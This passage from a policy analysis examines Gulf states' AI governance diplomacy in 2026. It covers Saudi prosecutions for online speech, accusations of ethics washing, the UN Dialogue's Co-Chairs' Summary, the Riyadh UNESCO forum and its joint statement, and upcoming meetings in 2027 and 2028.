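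Court documents make Saudi prosecutions for online speech easier to establish. In August 2023 Human Rights Watch, which had reviewed such documents, reported that a court had sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death over posts on X and activity on YouTube. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, confirmed the case on American television the next month. He said he was ashamed of it and blamed bad laws that the government was trying to change. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in 2024, but al-Ghamdi then received 30 years in prison.

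These cases matter for AI because the same governments would choose how to use tools that can search millions of posts or faces, and their data laws give people little protection against security agencies. None of the cases depended on a decision made by an AI system.

### The charge that ethics serves reputation

Human rights groups have long accused Gulf governments of using international events to improve their image. Before Dubai's world fair opened in 2021, Human Rights Watch accused the UAE of a decades-long effort to whitewash its reputation. When Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, Amnesty International called the choice of host hypocritical because Saudi Arabia was imprisoning people for what they had written online.

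The argument is easy to apply to AI ethics. A principle does not constrain a government if no resident can invoke it, while the summit that promotes it brings ministers, investors and good publicity. The argument fits several facts. The UAE's charter is voluntary, its data law does not bind ministries, and the DCO's first stated aim for its ethics programme is its own standing. But such a motive is hard to prove, and a government can want both a better image and better rules.

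The EU has also been accused of ethics washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write its ethics guidelines for AI, criticised them in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He objected that industry had dominated the expert group and that the group had dropped the idea of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would never allow. The EU later passed a binding AI law that bans some uses. Weak ethics guidelines can therefore come before binding law, though in Europe parliaments, courts and a free press pushed for it.

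### Can promises bind a government?

Defenders of engagement argue that states change over time when they host meetings and help draft texts. The political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink developed a version of this argument in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their account, a government under criticism first makes concessions that require little of it, such as endorsing a norm. Critics then quote the endorsement back to it, and it finds the norm increasingly hard to reject. This process also depends on domestic groups and foreign pressure working together, which is difficult when the domestic critics are in prison.

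Some Saudi evidence supports this view. The kingdom once had no general data protection law but has now issued dozens of decisions under one, and its draft AI policy would cover government bodies. A resident or lawyer can now cite recommendations on human review and redress from the DCO, a Saudi-founded organisation. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student once sentenced to 34 years for her tweets, left prison in February 2025, two months after the Internet Governance Forum. The forum may have helped, but a court had cut her sentence before it opened.

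The second defence, which a Gulf minister could reasonably raise, is that Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE are being held to a standard that others do not meet. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI treaty lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security. The United States promoted AI principles for years without a general federal privacy law for companies.

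The EU, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all have security exemptions, but the scope of these exemptions differs. EU data protection law covers a ministry that pays benefits, and the AI Act treats many systems that assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. The UAE exempts such a ministry entirely. Saudi Arabia is closer to the European model because its statute covers public bodies by default, although its exceptions for security and public interest are broad.

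European courts also rule against security services. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The campaigners and journalists who brought the case remained free to criticise the government while they waited for the ruling, whereas Mansoor was in prison when it came. No Gulf state is subject to a comparable court.

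The UAE could answer much of the criticism without reforming its security agencies. Its law already gives people a right to human review of decisions made by companies. It could extend that right to ministries' decisions on benefits, licences and fines, and let an authority outside the Cabinet hear complaints.

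## What Gulf states did after Geneva, July to December 2026

Saudi Arabia had planned two large AI meetings in Riyadh for the same week of September 2026, UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI and Saudi Arabia's own Global AI Summit, but only the UNESCO forum took place. It produced a joint statement, the clearest Gulf follow-up to the Dialogue within the UN system. The Dialogue's written outcome, the Co-Chairs' Summary, covers several subjects that Gulf ministers raised in July, but so many others raised them too that Gulf states can claim little credit for their inclusion.

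### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Summary was out by early September, when CADE reported that it was "finally" available. In it, López and Tammsaar describe four areas of "emerging convergence". The list below follows the wording in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
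- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, cooperation and access to technology are therefore essential.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI is too big a task for any one country, firm or organisation, so they have to work together, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for that.

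No government negotiated this text, so an idea's absence doesn't mean that anyone rejected it.

| Gulf position | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|
| Wider access to AI (Saudi Arabia, UAE) | Yes, but the co-chairs want capacity as well |
| Wider access to compute (Qatar) | Yes |
| Capacity-building (Bahrain) | Yes |
| Human rights (Qatar) | Yes, with an emphasis on children |
| Compatible rules (Qatar) | Yes, as "interoperable approaches" |
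| Respect for national priorities (Bahrain, and the Arab Group in June) | No |
| Access to AI as a human right (Saudi Arabia, in Okaz's account) | No |
| A treaty on AI risks (Bahrain) | No |
| The UN as custodian of AI (UAE) | No, its role is to convene |
| Governing outcomes (UAE, in WAM's account) | No |
| The DCO's Guidebook | No |

The text covers the general subjects but not the specific proposals, partly because the co-chairs were looking for convergence. That left little room for ideas that only one or two governments had suggested, and Bahrain had only begun to explore a treaty.

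The phrase "capacity, not access alone" is the most awkward one for Saudi Arabia, because Alswaha had built his speech around access. A health ministry that subscribes to an American chatbot has access to AI, but it has capacity only when its own staff can test the system, adapt it to local patients and decide to stop using it. According to CADE, the Summary highlights the need to move beyond access towards the ability to develop, shape and govern AI. On that view, a right to AI access would give developing countries only part of what they need, and the part that is easier to provide.

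Gulf data centres could provide access to AI or help build the capacity to develop it. Humain could sell a finished assistant to a government in East Africa, which would give the customer access. Giving a university there cheap computing time and help with training a Swahili model would also give the country some capacity.

The co-chairs' text could not take away a state's right to set its own AI policies, so the missing reference to national priorities is a smaller setback than it looks. The wording will matter more in the talks before the New York meeting, when governments have to agree on it themselves.

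### Which ideas came from the Gulf?

The concern about computing power was already widespread. In the UN's consultation before ministers spoke in Geneva, governments had made capacity-building their top priority. In August, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) treated the concentration of chips and infrastructure in the United States and China as a problem for middle powers and developing countries generally, without singling out the Gulf.

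Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* points out that civil society groups had also long complained about the power of a few technology companies and the lack of capacity in poorer countries. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, several groups set out what they thought the Summary should include. Because so many people asked for much the same thing, nobody can trace the co-chairs' wording on compute to Alswaha or Qatar's Al Mannai.

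Saudi Arabia has a better claim to the capacity-building network that Guterres announced in Geneva. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* describes how the idea developed in 2025:

1. Guterres published a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building.
2. Saudi Arabia and Kenya used an event at the General Assembly to gather support for a global network of training centres, based on that report.
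3. The UN's technology envoy invited governments to create "centers for exchange and cooperation" and offered to bring them into a UN-supported network, which would coordinate the centres and help them obtain contributions in kind.

The network that Guterres announced has almost the same name, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The idea seems to have come from the UN, while Saudi Arabia and Kenya worked to find governments to support it. Zawya reports that ICAIRE and the two governments co-hosted a session in Riyadh about the network, where SDAIA's deputy president, Sami Al-Muqeem, said the focus was on "action and implementation".

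This is the best example of a Gulf government helping to produce something that the UN then adopted. Its value will depend on what the centres do. A Saudi centre would help to close the gap that Alswaha described if it trained 50 Kenyan regulators a year or gave researchers free computing time, but not if it mostly held conferences.

The UN asked for contributions to bring people from developing countries to Geneva. Its published list of contributors includes the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, but no Gulf government. Gulf states may have paid for delegates in other ways. Still, air fares cost far less than a data centre, and paying for them would have helped some of the people Alswaha was worried about attend. The UN is still accepting contributions for New York.

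### The two September meetings

On 6 August, about six weeks before the Global AI Summit was due to open, SDAIA moved it to 7–9 September 2027. According to the official explanation in Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), the summit's international partners had asked for more time to consult on the programme because AI was developing so quickly. That is plausible, although AI will probably be developing at least as quickly in a year's time. Security concerns after the Iranian attacks on the region in March are a less likely explanation, because the UNESCO forum went ahead in the same city.

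The forum ran from 14 to 17 September, with its formal opening on the 15th. Published figures for attendance again need some care:

- Before the event, Alriyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* announced participation from 194 countries.
- On the opening day, Xinhua's Arabic service gave 1,200 participants, more than 100 speakers and over 30 sessions and workshops.
- allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a Senegalese news agency report, counted about 60 ministers and international representatives.

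All three rely on the Saudi state news agency, so the figures are the host's. The claim of 194 countries is doubtful because it would exceed the 163 delegations the UN counted at the Dialogue. It is close to UNESCO's entire membership, so it may be a count of the countries invited. The figure of 1,200 people is more believable and would make the forum less than half the size of the Geneva meeting.

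Saudi officials presented hosting the event as a mark of status. The culture minister said it reflected the kingdom's growing role, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026) reports that ICAIRE made a similar point afterwards. Hosting shows that UNESCO was willing to work with Saudi Arabia, but it is weak evidence that other governments have changed their policies because of Saudi proposals.

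### Alghamdi's case for the Saudi model

In his opening speech, Alghamdi argued that worries about advanced AI called for enforceable policies, tools for managing risk and institutions able to use them. He then listed Saudi Arabia's 2021 data protection law, its 2022 AI ethics principles, and the national AI risk management framework and AI ethics labels it added in 2026. Xinhua's Arabic report of the speech does not mention the draft Responsible AI Policy, on which SDAIA had consulted in April. That policy would do more to create specific duties than any of the listed measures except the data protection law.

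Alghamdi also said that more than a million people had learned the basics of AI through a national programme called SAMAI, and that the kingdom had accredited over 12,000 specialists. These are large numbers for a country of about 35 million. But a short introductory course differs greatly from a year of specialist training, and other governments at the forum would have needed to know the cost and results of either before copying it. The figures also concern people trained in Saudi Arabia, whereas in Geneva the kingdom had spoken about closing the gap between countries.

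Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, said the forum was meeting amid growing concern about AI safety, jobs, and the effect of data centres on energy, water and the environment. The concern about data centres applies directly to the building plans of the host, Saudi Arabia.

Gulf speakers in Geneva had almost stopped mentioning national discretion, but it came up again in Riyadh. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports Alghamdi's view that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to their own priorities and cultures. Saudi Arabia had told the General Assembly something similar in June, on behalf of the Arab Group. Alswaha's three-minute speech in July was probably an exception, and the older position is the better guide to what Saudi negotiators will ask for in 2027.

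### The Riyadh statement

The joint statement came out of a closed ministerial session on 15 September. According to allAfrica, it asks for:

- continued use of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI as a common framework
- more help from UNESCO for governments that are writing national AI strategies, taking account of their different circumstances, cultures and languages
- special attention to developing countries, particularly in Africa, and to gaps in AI capacity and infrastructure
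- cooperation between governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society on problems that cross borders

Fewer parties issued the statement than the attendance suggests. A Saudi Press Agency report in Al-Yaum describes it as a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE. Alghamdi represented both Saudi Arabia and ICAIRE, whose board he chairs. The ministers present may well have agreed with the text, but there is no published list of governments that signed it.

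The statement's content is also familiar. Before the forum, UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, said that countries were turning ethical principles into policies and institutions (Qatar News Agency, 2026). The paragraph on Africa fits with Saudi Arabia's work with Kenya, but the accounts of the statement don't specify any amount of money or computing power, or any number of training places.

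The reference to the 2021 Recommendation, which says governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, could be the most demanding part. Saudi Arabia has therefore endorsed, in Riyadh, a non-binding framework that critics can cite against it, though doing so inside the kingdom may be dangerous.

Amnesty International's objection to Riyadh as host of the 2024 Internet Governance Forum applies at least as strongly to a forum on ethics. Closing the ministerial session to the public did not help. Ministers often speak more freely in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there brought up surveillance or the imprisonment of critics.

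### The Guidebook since July

The Guidebook that the Digital Cooperation Organization launched in Geneva had no publicly known adopters by early December. Its procurement template should be the first part to be visibly adopted, because a ministry can add an audit clause to its next AI contract without parliament's approval, and the clause would normally appear in a published tender.

The Riyadh statement did little to encourage adoption of the Guidebook. Although SDAIA and ICAIRE had helped to launch it, the statement asked for more support from UNESCO and its tools, and allAfrica's account does not mention the Guidebook. A small ministry that followed the statement's advice would therefore start with UNESCO. The obvious reason is diplomatic, since UNESCO was co-hosting the event and would not expect to advertise another organisation's manual.

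The DCO has done better at finding potential users. If all eight candidates it announced in August join, its membership will grow from 16 to 24. The candidates include Kenya and Zambia, neither of which was on the list of applicants reported in February. Kenya was already Saudi Arabia's partner in the capacity-building network. The timing suggests that Saudi capacity-building work is helping the DCO attract African governments, though Kenya may simply want the organisation's help with digital trade.

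### Two proposals in November

Two initiatives in November asked governments for more than a statement of principles. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. France and Canada signed, but it is unclear whether any Gulf state did.

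Signing would benefit Gulf governments because they buy foreign models and could hear sooner when one fails. The promise to share warnings would also help SDAIA with its plan to monitor AI incidents in the Middle East. Signing would commit them to little, because the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

Guterres's proposal is harder for the Gulf states. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Less than two weeks later, it was too early to judge the Gulf response. In July the UAE's Al Olama had assured him of support for the UN's efforts to build "a global framework for cooperation" on AI, according to Aletihad (2026). Such a framework could consist of training and shared research, whereas independent oversight would let someone outside a government examine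 how that government, or a company on its territory, was managing risk.

In its June statement, the Arab Group asked for consensus and for national control of AI policy, which suggests resistance to the idea. Bahrain has the most reason to welcome the idea, because a UN process with a deadline would give it a forum for its treaty work. If Bahrain stays silent, its treaty proposal will look much less serious.

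### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

Gulf governments will have several chances to take their July positions further.

| Date | Occasion | Gulf role |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, New York | Participants |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | UAE is the Swiss host's partner |
| 7–9 September 2027 | Global AI Summit, Riyadh | Saudi Arabia hosts |
| From September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | All six states take part as UN members |
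| 2028 | AI summit, UAE | UAE hosts |

Gulf states have less control over the New York meeting, where governments are supposed to reach common understandings, than over any other, and the most over the meetings they host. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, to lead the second Dialogue, according to the United Nations. The choice of South Korea may interest Saudi Arabia, because its representative in Geneva called access to AI a basic right. Cha cannot simply promote the idea, because a co-chair has to be even-handed, but South Korea is an obvious government to ask for help with a draft if Saudi Arabia wants to pursue it.

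The postponed Riyadh summit now falls shortly before or around the start of the General Assembly session that will review the Compact and decide whether the Dialogue continues. The new date could help Saudi Arabia, which will be able to gather ministers and seek a common position as the decision approaches. The original date was a year too early for that.

Chatham House suggests two kinds of work for smaller groups of countries in the meantime, one of which is pooling computing power. Its examples come from Europe, Brazil and Africa. Brazil's plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative prices its computing services in local currencies, which protects customers from a rise in the dollar. The UAE or Saudi Arabia could make a similar offer to members of the capacity-building network, stating the number of computing hours and the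 price. Other governments could easily compare that offer with the speeches in Geneva.

Costa Rica made the other suggestion, a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent paperwork, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in several languages. The Arab Group should find this acceptable, because no government would have to give up control of its policy. The DCO's existing risk categories could serve as a starting point, although it would first have to fix the scoring. Gulf states could also help test models in Arabic. A shared, public set of test questions would be useful to every Arab government, including those that cannot afford a data centre.
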